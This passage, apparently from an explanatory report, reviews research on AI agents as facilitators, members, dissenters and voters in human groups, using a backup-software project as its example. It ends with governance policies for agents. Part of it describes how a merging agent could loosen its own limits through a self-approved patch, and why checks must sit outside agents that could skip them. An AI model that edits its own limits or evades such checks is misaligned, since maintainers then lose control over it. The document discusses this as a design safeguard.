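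Parisi and colleagues suggest how this happened, based on the transcripts. When somebody proposed an unusual split, the facilitator tended to repeat it while summing up, which could make one person's idea look like a natural starting point for the group. A human chair might well do the same, but the experiment had no human facilitators for comparison.

A facilitator with neutral instructions can thus still affect the result. Checking the prompt for bias wouldn't have revealed the problem here, because the suggested mechanism doesn't depend on the model preferring one charity to another. The new split wasn't a mistake, since there was no correct one, but a group may believe that it reached a decision unaided when the order and wording of a summary helped to shape it. Participants even reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the split changed.

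Three maintainers could never detect a shift of five points in their own decisions. Writing down their preferences beforehand might not protect them, because the participants in the charity experiment had done that. The maintainers could tell the agent to list all the proposals side by side or to leave figures out of its summaries. Either instruction would address the suspected cause, though Parisi and colleagues tested neither.

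### Ordinary members

An agent's knowledge of the options makes a large difference when it joins a group as a member, whereas a facilitator can be useful without knowing anything about them. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) asked 81 teams of students in Germany to pick the best of four pilots in a hidden profile task. The students talked face to face, and most teams could also consult Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that the researchers introduced as part of the team.

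| Team | Number of teams | Chose the best pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | 25 | 28% |
| Three people, and an AI with all the facts | 28 | 68% |
| Two people, and an AI with the third person's facts | 28 | 29% |

With four pilots to choose from, a team that guessed would be right 25% of the time.

An AI that holds all the facts is more like a document that contains the answer than like a colleague. Teams only had to ask it and believe it, and 79% followed its recommendation. The last row is closer to most real groups, where an agent has read only some of the relevant material. In that row, Alex's own facts pointed to a wrong pilot, so teams were right to be wary of its advice, though they still needed its facts.

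Teams whose AI agent, Alex, had only part of the information mentioned 58% of the facts that only one member held, compared with 39% in the all-human teams. They also discussed Alex's contributions at length. But in each of the eight of these teams that chose the best pilot, at least one person had preferred that pilot before the discussion began. Zercher and colleagues think people discounted what Alex alone knew because nobody else could confirm it.

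GPT-3.5 is several generations old. A current model might recognise that it had only some of the information and ask the others for theirs before recommending anyone. It would still have to persuade people of facts they couldn't check. The reviewing agent in the backup project could make this easier by linking each claim to the test or line of code that supports it.

In a hidden profile task, the group's members already have all the facts between them, so the task can't show what an agent adds by looking things up. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes agents that search the internet during a forecasting team's meeting and speak up unasked. It builds on an earlier fantasy baseball experiment, whose results suggested that teams benefited from an agent that answered questions in their discussion.

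Adding a member can also change how the people in a group talk to each other. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen teams of two students and an AI with seventeen teams of three students. The AI was a small Gemini model with a fixed personality, and each team had eighteen minutes to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The researchers analysed the conversations and asked the students about their experience. Such a dilemma has no agreed answer, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether an AI improves a decision. It is also hard to attribute a change in the students' conversation to the AI alone, because the teams with an AI had one person fewer and two people talk differently from three. *Out of sync* (2026) follows student teams with an AI teammate for five weeks, using chat logs, surveys and spoken reflections. It also measures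 how the teams talked and what they thought of the collaboration, not whether they decided well.

Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles*, had six groups of four employees solve escape-room puzzles. Each group worked without AI, with an AI facilitator and with an AI peer that offered ideas. Most of them soon ignored the facilitator because its summaries repeated what they had just said. The peer gave some useful hints and reminders, but it also interrupted people with suggestions about a different part of the puzzle. Some participants spoke less to their colleagues because they were busy with the AI, and one called it a "fifth person that you interact with kind of alone." These results are preliminary because the study had only six groups and relied mostly on interviews.

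### The share of agents in a group

As agents become cheaper, a group may have several of them in its discussions. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of agents in groups of 24. In each of forty rounds, the software paired participants at random and showed both partners the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each wrote a sentence describing it, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. More similar sentences earned more money. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were in the group.

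| Share of agents | People | Agents | Similarity of final descriptions (1 = identical) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

A few agents seem to have helped people converge on a common description. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, the people and the agents moved toward different descriptions. When agents made up three quarters, agreement recovered, but on the kind of description the agents favored. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen settled on words such as "triangle" and "square". The six people in the group with eighteen agents came to use its final description themselves, but they agreed with it less than people in the group with three agents agreed with theirs.

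Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their similarity. They all ran on the same model, so they described the figure similarly from the start, and they changed their wording less than people did. When the researchers told the agents to keep even more firmly to their wording, agreement fell further. People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but this reluctance disappeared in the group with eighteen agents.

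The exact percentages deserve little weight. The participant numbers imply one group at each share, so the dip in the middle could partly reflect an unusual group. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 33.3% condition with a weaker model, the similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. The groups also had to agree on any description rather than find the best option.

Agents make up 40% of the backup project, with two agents and three maintainers, but that share doesn't support any conclusion about a group of five with fixed roles. The explanation is more useful than the percentages. If Ruta, Joel and Wen each brought a personal agent and all three ran on the same model, the agents might agree because they were alike. The maintainers could easily mistake this for three independent opinions, even if they gave the agents no vote.

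### Drafters and dissenters

The best-known drafting agent is the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). Group members write their opinions on a social or political question, and a language model drafts a statement that they might all accept. The members criticise the draft, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and often moved toward a shared position afterwards. The researchers found the same pattern in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

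These results concern agreement and preference. They don't show that people moved toward better positions, which would be hard to establish for most political questions. The charity experiment is also a reason for caution, since the facilitator seems to have changed the outcome just by repeating proposals. A drafter could have more influence than a facilitator because it chooses every word of the text the group considers. Córdova and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their facilitator, which was meant to leave decisions to people, and systems that ask a group to approve a draft.

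An agent could still help the maintainers by drafting their reply to the housing co-op. If Joel and Wen blame each other, each could send the agent a private account of what happened. Before approving the draft, both should check that it still contains the point they care about most, because a draft that nobody objects to may leave out whatever was in dispute.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues studied groups that received a recommendation from an AI model. They added a second AI as a devil's advocate, which objected either to the recommendation or to the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that objecting to the recommendation could help groups judge when to rely on it. Groups generally didn't find the work much more demanding with the devil's advocate present.

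The backup project lacked something close to this. Joel trusted the low-risk rating on the bad patch, and no one had the job of arguing against it. A dissenter told to dispute every low-risk rating on the deletion code might have asked what the patch would do to a computer that was switched off for a month.

Later experiments have built on the idea without isolating its effect on decisions. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested also played devil's advocate, and most participants saw it do so, but nearly all of them also saw it summarize. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies groups where junior members disagree with senior ones. One version of its agent raised counterarguments, and another acted as a mediator. With the mediator, people wrote more text but didn't send significantly more messages, and some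 said in interviews that it amplified the junior members' views. Participants rated the quality of their own decisions, which is weaker evidence than checking those decisions against a known right answer.

If Wen objects to a patch, Ruta and Joel can infer that Wen may know something they don't. They can't infer this when an agent instructed to dissent objects, even a good one, because it would have objected to a good patch too. The maintainers have to judge its argument on the merits every time, and if most of its objections lead to no changes, they will probably stop reading them. It makes sense to use such an agent only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

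### Better decisions or better-liked discussions

The evidence that an agent improves a group's decisions is strongest when it acts as facilitator, but that evidence comes from one experiment, and a larger one found no gain. An agent that took part as an ordinary member improved decisions when it held all the facts, which an agent in a working group rarely does, and made no difference when it held only some. There are early signs that an agent acting as dissenter helps people judge an AI's advice better. The evidence for an agent that drafts statements for the group is that people like the statements and come to agree on them.

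People in the charity experiment preferred a facilitator that didn't measurably help them agree, so popularity is a poor guide to which role an agent should play. For a choice like the deletion code, the maintainers could use an agent to collect what each of them knows before anyone states a preference. Alsobay and colleagues suggest alternating between gathering information and reflecting on it, and comparing the options in stages, because their groups often chose the wrong city even with the right facts in front of them. The agent could list the facts for each repair and who supplied each one. Ruta, Joel and Wen would then go through the list together and decide how much each fact should count.

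## Whether an agent should have a vote

If Ruta, Joel and Wen still disagree about the deletion code after going through the facts, they will probably vote. One of them may suggest giving the reviewing agent a vote too, because it has read every line of the program.

There are two reasons to give someone a vote. One is accuracy, meaning that the group is more likely to choose correctly if it counts that vote. The other is standing, a claim to take part because the decision binds or affects the voter. Either reason can apply without the other. An expert witness may know more than anyone on the jury but has no vote. Every member of a housing co-op can vote on the roof repairs, including those who know nothing about roofs.

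### The jury theorem

The accuracy argument for giving the agent a vote has three premises: the question has a right answer, the agent is right more often than not, and adding voters who are right more often than not makes a majority more reliable. The third premise comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the theorem for a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, with $p$ above one half, and that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the odds for any other. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If $p$ is below one half, that chance falls toward zero.

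For three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three maintainers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 + 0.441). The table shows what happens when two agents join and each voter has one vote.

| Voters | Majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| Three maintainers, each right 70% of the time | 78.4% |
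| The same, plus two independent agents at 80% | 88.7% |
| The same, plus two copies of one model at 80% | 84.7% |
| The same, plus two independent agents at 60% | 78.1% |
| The same, plus two copies of one model at 60% | 72.1% |

The copies in this example always vote alike, so they decide every question that splits the maintainers, which is 63% of all questions. A two-to-one majority of these maintainers is right in 70% of cases, so letting the copies decide helps only if they are right more often than that. Copies that are right 60% of the time are more accurate than chance but still make the group less accurate. The third premise is therefore false as it stands, and holds only if the theorem's other two conditions, equal ability and independence, are also met.

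### How independent the models are

Asking each agent separately doesn't make their votes statistically independent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from votes not influencing each other. Voters who never speak can still make the same mistake because they read the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking. On the Friday of the bad merge, the tests passed. Anyone who relied on them would have approved the patch, so ten more voters who did the same would only have made the majority larger.

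Language models tend to make the same judgments, including the same mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes models that received requests for trading signals separately and agreed without communicating. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but majority voting could not reliably select it.

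Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ voters' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, they carry about as much information as this many independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

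Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes, and by the same formula, two agents with this correlation are worth about 1.4. The panel of nine was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent voters of the same ability would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli warns that the correlation may be different in code review.

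People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. This estimate treats the people as interchangeable and scores them against a majority that includes them, which may make the estimate too high.

Studies disagree on how much it helps to choose the second agent from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. In Kohli's panel, the developer made little difference, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested fifteen small models on rough numerical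 estimates, found no clear difference either. It also suggests that two copies of a model do not always agree, because repeated answers from one model varied independently around its usual answer to a question. Averaging two answers reduces this variation but not any error in the usual answer.

### Weighted votes

If voters differ in ability, counting them equally wastes information. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best rule for independent voters when both options are equally likely to be right at the start. Each vote gets the weight

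$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the option with the larger total wins. The fraction is the odds that the voter is right. Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their odds, and adding logarithms does the same thing. With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one at 70% gets 0.85, and one at 80% gets 1.39. A voter at 50% gets nothing.

When the maintainers split two to one, two of their weights cancel and the majority leads by 0.85. An agent that is 60% accurate adds only 0.41 to the other side, so it should never overturn a majority of the maintainers. As long as all three maintainers vote, the agent has no influence on the result, and game theorists call such a voter a dummy. Two independent agents that are each 60% accurate have a combined weight of 0.81, still slightly less than the majority's lead of 0.85.

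An agent that is 80% accurate should decide whenever the three maintainers split, but it shouldn't overrule them when they all agree, since their combined weight is then 2.54. Two independent agents with the same accuracy have a combined weight of 2.77, so the best rule would let them overrule three unanimous maintainers, although this only raises the group's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.1%. A group that objects to this has a reason other than accuracy for preferring its members' votes.

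Shapley and Grofman also deal with voters who err together. They advise treating these voters as a bloc, finding the bloc's best internal rule, and giving the bloc a single weight based on how often it is right. Two copies of a model that is right 80% of the time would share one weight of 1.39.

### Knowing how often an agent is right

All of this depends on $p$, which nobody in the backup project knows. The natural way to estimate it is from a record of past decisions. If the reviewing agent has been right on 14 patches out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, a range that includes both the useless agent and the one that should settle every split. Narrowing this to ten percentage points either way would take about eighty decisions, or forty weeks at two high-risk patches a week, and the project may well have switched to another model by then.

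The record also has gaps. The fault in the bad patch was discovered only when a co-op reopened after five weeks, and the maintainers may never find out that a patch they rejected was good. An agent's $p$ also varies by task. The agent could be right 95% of the time about the manual and 60% about the deletion code, where the vote matters more and there are fewer past cases.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) examines how to weight votes when records are short. Putting the observed rate straight into the formula is risky because an agent with five right answers out of five gets an infinite weight and outvotes everybody. The paper analyses a more cautious weight, the observed rate minus one half. The agent would then get 0.5, and three maintainers with records of 70% would get 0.2 each, so the agent could settle a split among them but not overrule all three.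 The paper also shows that no rule is best for every set of abilities, so the group has to choose how cautious to be.

Where there is no record, Shapley and Grofman suggest that voters rate one another, but raters also make mistakes. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a rater who is right with probability $p_j$ as perceiving someone else's ability $p_e$ as $p_jp_e+(1-p_j)(1-p_e)$. A maintainer who is right 70% of the time would rate an agent who is right 80% of the time at 62%, and another 70% maintainer at 58%. The order is still correct, but everyone's ability appears closer to 50% than it is.

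A group could also collect probabilities instead of votes. *General Representation of Epistemically Optimal Procedures* (Dietrich, 2006) shows that if each person states how likely an option is to be correct, the best rule needs no separate figures for their ability. But an agent that says it is "95% sure" has to be right in about 95% of such cases, and the group still needs a record of its past answers to check that.

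### Panels of people and models

The strongest evidence that people and models do better together comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform, along with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians and lists from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians worked separately, and a program combined the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to sources that had done well on a separate set of cases.

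Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five combined did better than 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician to a model still improved the result, because physicians and models missed different things. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases. Models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, usually helped a little.

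This method is less suited to voting on a patch. There are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers rarely match each other the way right ones do. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all voters who are wrong agree. The program also learned its weights from hundreds of cases with known answers, which a small project doesn't have. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound on what clinics could expect, partly because the platform's editors may have left out very common and very rare cases. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best of them gained least from a physician's help, so adding a person to a current model may help less.

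Earlier research was less encouraging. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations worked better on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and on creating content. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all the AI systems in them are now obsolete. In such studies, a person typically sees the AI's answer and then decides, whereas in a vote the two answers are counted separately. Someone who can't tell when the AI is right may overrule it when it is, and giving the AI's vote a fixed weight prevents that.

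There is little newer evidence on mixed panels. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (2026) averaged a model's score with senior clinicians' confidence, giving each equal weight. The model alone was right 97% of the time, the clinicians 96.8%, and the combination 98.1%. With 100 cases, the gain from combining them was about one case. For junior clinicians, the study gave the model 70% of the weight. The model analyzed images for one narrow task, so the study has little bearing on agents that review code.

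The accuracy argument for giving an agent a vote is thus sound in principle but hard for a small group to apply. It also covers only questions with a right answer, such as whether a patch can destroy a user's backups. Whether the project should release monthly or quarterly depends on how much evening work three volunteers are willing to do. Nitzan and Paroush assume that the voters have identical objectives. If Joel wants speed and Wen wants free weekends, that assumption fails and there is no $p$ to estimate.

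### Standing

Political theorists usually decide who may vote using one of two principles. The all-affected principle includes everyone a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone it binds. Beckman and Rosenberg (2022), in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, apply both to AI. They write that, on the conventional view, an AI system qualifies if and only if it is affected or subjected "in relevant ways".

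The argument against an agent's standing is that it is neither affected by the group's decisions nor bound by its rules in the relevant way. The maintainers can vote to switch the merging agent off, and their policy binds it more tightly than it binds Joel, so the argument depends on the word "relevant". A decision affects Wen in the relevant way because Wen has interests that it can help or harm. Nobody has shown that the merging agent has interests, though nobody has shown that no AI system ever could. A rule binds Wen in the relevant way because Wen can understand it, object to it, break it and answer for breaking it. A setting that makes a merge impossible is more like a locked door than a rule. A language model that follows written instructions is a less clear case, because it can understand a rule and still break it. But it can't answer for doing so, and the other members can hold it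 to a rule only by changing its access or instructions.

The argument also depends on one of the two principles being right, and the all-affected principle gives odd results in a small group. The bad merge affected the housing co-op far more than it affected Joel, yet no one proposes giving the co-op's treasurer a vote on patches. If being affected were enough, thousands of users would have a stronger claim to a vote than the reviewing agent. In practice, volunteer projects and co-ops give votes to members, people whom the others have admitted and who share the work and the blame. An agent does some of the work. Its interests, if it turned out to have any, would give the members reason to consider them, as a clinic considers the interests of patients who have no vote on its rota, but wouldn't by themselves make the agent a member.

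Standing also explains why the maintainers have equal votes. Shapley and Grofman consider three voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The group is most accurate if the third voter decides everything, but if the first improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule. Few groups would let a member gain and lose a vote in this way. The philosopher David Estlund, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, grants that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can establish this beyond reasonable doubt. On his view, those without a vote could therefore rightly object to being ruled by the rest. Wen could make the same objection to an agent whose vote counted for more than Wen's.

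### Proxies

An agent without standing of its own might still vote on behalf of someone who has it. Suppose Wen is travelling and authorises a personal agent to vote in Wen's place. There are still three votes, each belonging to a member, so the objection from standing doesn't apply.

The proxy should be good at voting as Wen would. Suppose it does so 90% of the time and its mistakes are random. Wen is right 70% of the time, so the proxy is right 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). When it votes with Ruta and Joel, the group reaches the right answer 76.7% of the time, compared with 70% if the two of them toss a coin whenever they disagree. An agent that ignored Wen's views and was right 80% of the time would raise the group's accuracy to 82.6%, but it would no longer be casting Wen's vote.

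A proxy has difficulty with new information. If Ruta brings up a fact during the discussion that would have changed Wen's mind, a proxy with fixed instructions votes the old way, and one with discretion has to guess. The proxy may also lack information that only Wen has, such as the email about the idle machine. Proxies therefore suit questions that a member has seen in advance and can give instructions on. If the project can't undo a change, waiting for Wen is usually better. If all three members sent proxies built on the same model, their votes would all be valid but would reflect something close to a single opinion. Members can reduce these risks by naming the question the proxy may vote on, letting the absent member cancel the vote within a few days, and recording the vote as that member's own act.

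### Whoever adds agents adds votes

Suppose the maintainers give each agent a vote, making five votes in total, and Joel writes the instructions for two of the voters. If the agents tend to follow Joel's priorities, he has a majority without persuading anyone. Ruta could respond by adding two more agents in an afternoon. Giving each person one vote is safe partly because people are hard to copy. Admitting a fourth maintainer takes months of getting to know someone and the agreement of the existing three.

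Capping the agents at one vote between them, in line with Shapley and Grofman's bloc rule, stops the race to add agents but doesn't settle who writes the instructions behind that vote. Requiring each voting agent to use a different model wouldn't work well either, since Kohli's nine models were worth only about two votes and one person could still set up all of them. The simplest protection is to make the number of votes depend only on the number of members. A project can write weighted votes for agents into a governance language (a notation for decision rules that software can apply), but the software will accept any weight, even one nobody can justify.

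### Veto, tie-break or recorded opinion

An agent's judgement can affect a decision in ways other than a vote. The next table compares three of them for a patch that all three maintainers decide on by majority. It assumes that everyone is equally good at recognising good and bad patches and that the agent's errors are independent of theirs.

| Agent's power | Bad patches merged (agent at 80%) | Good patches refused (agent at 80%) | Bad patches merged (agent at 60%) | Good patches refused (agent at 60%) |
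| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded opinion that changes nobody's vote | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Decides whenever the maintainers split | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Veto | 4.3% | 37.3% | 8.6% | 53.0% |

Even the poor agent's veto blocks most of the bad patches that would otherwise get through, but it also blocks more than half of the good ones. A veto that two maintainers can lift is more useful because it delays a patch and makes people look again, but leaves the final decision with them. The delay is probably worth it for the deletion code, where a mistake can't be undone.

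An agent that votes only when people are evenly divided could still decide many questions. With Wen away, Ruta and Joel would disagree 42% of the time, and the agent alone would decide each of those questions. A tie-break rule such as "Keep the current version until Wen is back" gives no one extra power, though it favours whoever prefers the current version.

The agent's recorded opinion isn't counted as a vote, so its value depends on whether and when people read it. If they read it before deciding, they may move toward the agent's view, and then their votes are no longer independent evidence. To prevent this, the maintainers could each write down a decision before seeing the agent's opinion.

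Zöller and colleagues mention a procedure that takes less work, the hybrid confirmation tree, which brings in a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. In the backup project, Ruta would decide on a patch, the program would then reveal the agent's opinion, and Wen would settle any disagreement. With an independent agent that is right 80% of the time, this procedure gets 82.6% of patches right, and Wen has to review only 38% of them. All three maintainers voting on every patch get 78.4% right. With an agent that is right 60% of the time, the procedure's accuracy drops to 74.2%, so it saves work but is less accurate than the vote. In either case, at least one person who reviewed the patch agrees with the decision.

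## Writing automation policies that a group can change

Ruta, Joel and Wen could adopt any of these procedures in one phone call, but the merging agent would keep following its settings file. If the three agree to wait forty-eight hours before an automatic merge and nobody edits the file, the agent will still merge after twelve. A group therefore needs its rules written both as sentences that every member can understand and dispute, and as settings that software can apply to a patch when no member is available.

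*What Should an Interface for Designing Governance Do?* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021) describes bylaws as legal prose that becomes so precise that it loses its meaning for most members. Voting software for cryptocurrency projects makes a decision look like a simple count and hides the process around it. One alternative is CommunityRule, a tool that asks members specific questions about how their group should work.

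Software needs a stricter definition of a policy. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues define a policy in computing as an explicit representation that a machine can process and that guides an autonomous party's decisions. Joel's settings file is a policy by this definition, but an agreement made over the phone isn't.

### The parts of a policy

A policy for agents needs eight parts. The table's last column shows the backup project's rule for low-risk patches as it stood on the day of the bad merge.

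| Part | What it settles | The rule that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Which agents, files and tasks the policy covers | Every patch to the shared code |
| Permitted actions | What the agent may do | Merge the patch |
| Conditions | What must be true first | Tests pass, at most forty lines change, the reviewing agent finds no fault |
| Approvers | Whose consent the action needs | Nobody's, though any maintainer could object |
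| Deadline | How long people have, and what happens if they stay silent | Twelve hours, then the agent merges |
| Record | What the group can look up later | The rating and the merge, without reasons |
| Expiry | When the rule lapses unless the group renews it | Never |
| Amendment rule | Who may change the policy, and how | Nothing agreed, so whoever could edit the file |

The missing amendment rule can let the merging agent loosen its own limit. Projects often keep an agent's settings in the shared code, where anyone can propose a change to them. A patch that raises the limit from forty lines to four hundred is one line long and passes every test. If the reviewing agent finds no fault with it, the merging agent will apply it after twelve hours of silence. The policy's scope therefore has to exclude changes to the policy itself.

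### A governance language for projects with agents

Ait and colleagues designed a small programming notation for such rules. They also surveyed 25 popular projects, of which two described their governance in full, 17 in part and six not at all. Only four gave a time for review. The share with a partial description had risen from 32% to 68% since an earlier survey, mainly because more projects now explain how to contribute.

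In the notation, a participant is a person or an agent, and either can have a role, such as maintainer, and a vote weight. An agent also has attributes for its autonomy, its confidence, and how well it can explain its decisions. A project could use these attributes to let an agent that explains itself poorly support a decision but not make it.

A policy applies to a whole project, an activity such as testing, or a single task. It can require a majority vote, a larger majority, consensus, or a decision by a leader, with a fallback if the leader doesn't act. It can also use lazy consensus, which treats silence as agreement, similar to the merging agent's rule. Projects can combine policies in sequence or require several to pass, and can add conditions such as a deadline or a minimum number of participants.

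A program called the decision engine applies the policy on GitHub. When a pull request arrives, the engine finds the policies that cover it and sets the deadline. It stores each vote with its author, time and reasons, then counts the votes at the deadline and carries out the result.

The example that Ait and colleagues print has three maintainers: Joe, Paul and an agent called Mike. The policy excludes Paul from voting and accepts a change if at least 40% of the vote is positive after ten days. Joe's vote has a weight of 0.7. Mike has a confidence of 0.8 but no stated weight, and the paper gives no default. Whether Mike could approve a change against Joe's vote depends on that missing number. If Mike's weight is $w$, Mike's share reaches the threshold when

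$$\frac{w}{w+0.7} \geq 0.4, \quad\text{or}\quad w \geq 0.47.$$

The next table assumes that Paul's vote would have a weight of 1.

| Mike's weight | Mike's share if Paul could vote | Mike's share with Paul excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 19% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 53% |
| 1 | 37% | 59% |

Excluding one person can therefore give an agent the power to approve changes alone. A project might exclude Paul for a good reason, such as Paul having written the patch, and not notice this effect. At a weight of 1, Joe's share is 41%, so either voter can approve a change over the other's objection. If the engine counts only votes cast and Joe forgets to vote, the agent can approve a change alone at any weight.

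The language already lets the project fix this by requiring at least two participants or adding a second policy under which a person must approve. But whoever writes a rule has to think of this, and the printed rule looks harmless. A group should test its policy on a few awkward cases before switching it on, including one where a member is away and one where a member can't vote.

Modeling Languages' *Bridging governance gaps in human agent collaboration* gives a second example, which covers changes to a project's Chinese documentation. Chinese speakers' votes have more weight, and the weight of an agent's vote depends on its confidence in its own results. An overconfident agent would therefore get a bigger vote, and accurate weights are hard to choose in general.

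Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein (2020) had built a related system, PolicyKit, for online communities on platforms such as Slack and Reddit. Members write each policy as a few short functions. One picks out the actions the policy covers, another checks whether an action has passed, has failed or is still waiting, and others carry out the result. PolicyKit also has constitution policies, which govern changes to the rules themselves. If a member wants to alter a voting threshold, the change has to pass under a constitution policy before the software applies it.

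*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols that agents use to find each other, exchange messages or reach tools. None included voting or a way to preserve dissent, so a group has to add these itself.

### Rules about a sequence of actions

Two actions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the reviewing agent can already comment publicly on patches, and the maintainers also let it read the project's support inbox. If it reads a private email and quotes it in a comment, it has leaked the email, but checking the comment alone won't reveal where the text came from.

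Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write a rule for such cases as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

$A$ is the agent, including registered details such as its owner and purpose. $P_i$ is the path, or everything the agent has done so far on this task. $s^*$ is the action it proposes next, and $\Sigma$ is a shared record of what all the agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would break rule $j$.

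For the inbox, the function would return 1 if the agent has read the inbox and proposes a public comment that no maintainer has approved, and 0 otherwise. If the reviewing agent passes the email to another agent that posts the comment, only the shared record $\Sigma$ connects the two steps.

Ordinary access permissions are a special case that ignores the path. They could stop the leak only by removing access to the inbox or the ability to comment, both of which are useful to the project.

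To combine several rules, Kaptein and colleagues calculate

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j \bigl(1-\pi_j\bigr),$$

which they interpret as the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. Scores of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.6. This is correct only if the rules fail independently. Ten rules that each give 0.1 because of the same doubt would produce a score of 0.65, even though the real risk might be 0.1. Yes-or-no rules avoid the problem, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to be of that kind.

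The check has to happen before the action and outside the agent, because an agent that is only told to consult the rules can skip them. It must also always give the same answer for the same inputs, so that anyone can reproduce a decision later. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one more step in the path, which a rule can look for. Such a rule can confirm that Wen clicked "approve" but can't confirm that Wen read the patch.

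Another of their rules compares a digital fingerprint of the agent's current definition with that of the approved version. If the fingerprint had covered the settings file, the merging agent would have stopped when Joel raised the limit and stayed stopped until someone registered the new version. The check might not detect a supplier changing the model but keeping its name. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how many useful actions such rules would block by mistake.

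### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

Access settings can allow or forbid an action, but they don't create a duty to do something afterwards. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, use a policy language that can. "Deontic" refers to the logic of what one may, must or must not do. Their scheme has five kinds of statement, which the backup project could use like this:

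| Kind of statement | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Permission | The merging agent may merge low-risk patches. |
| Prohibition | The merging agent may not merge changes to the deletion code. |
| Obligation | After each automatic merge, the agent must post a summary within an hour. |
| Dispensation | A spelling correction needs no summary. |
| Priority | A named maintainer's approval overrides the ban on merging changes to the deletion code. |

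The default is to refuse anything that no rule permits. Without a stated priority, the result of a conflict between rules can depend on the order in which somebody wrote them. The language also lets a rule apply to a category, so a ban on merging "code that deletes backups" covers any file once somebody adds it to that category.

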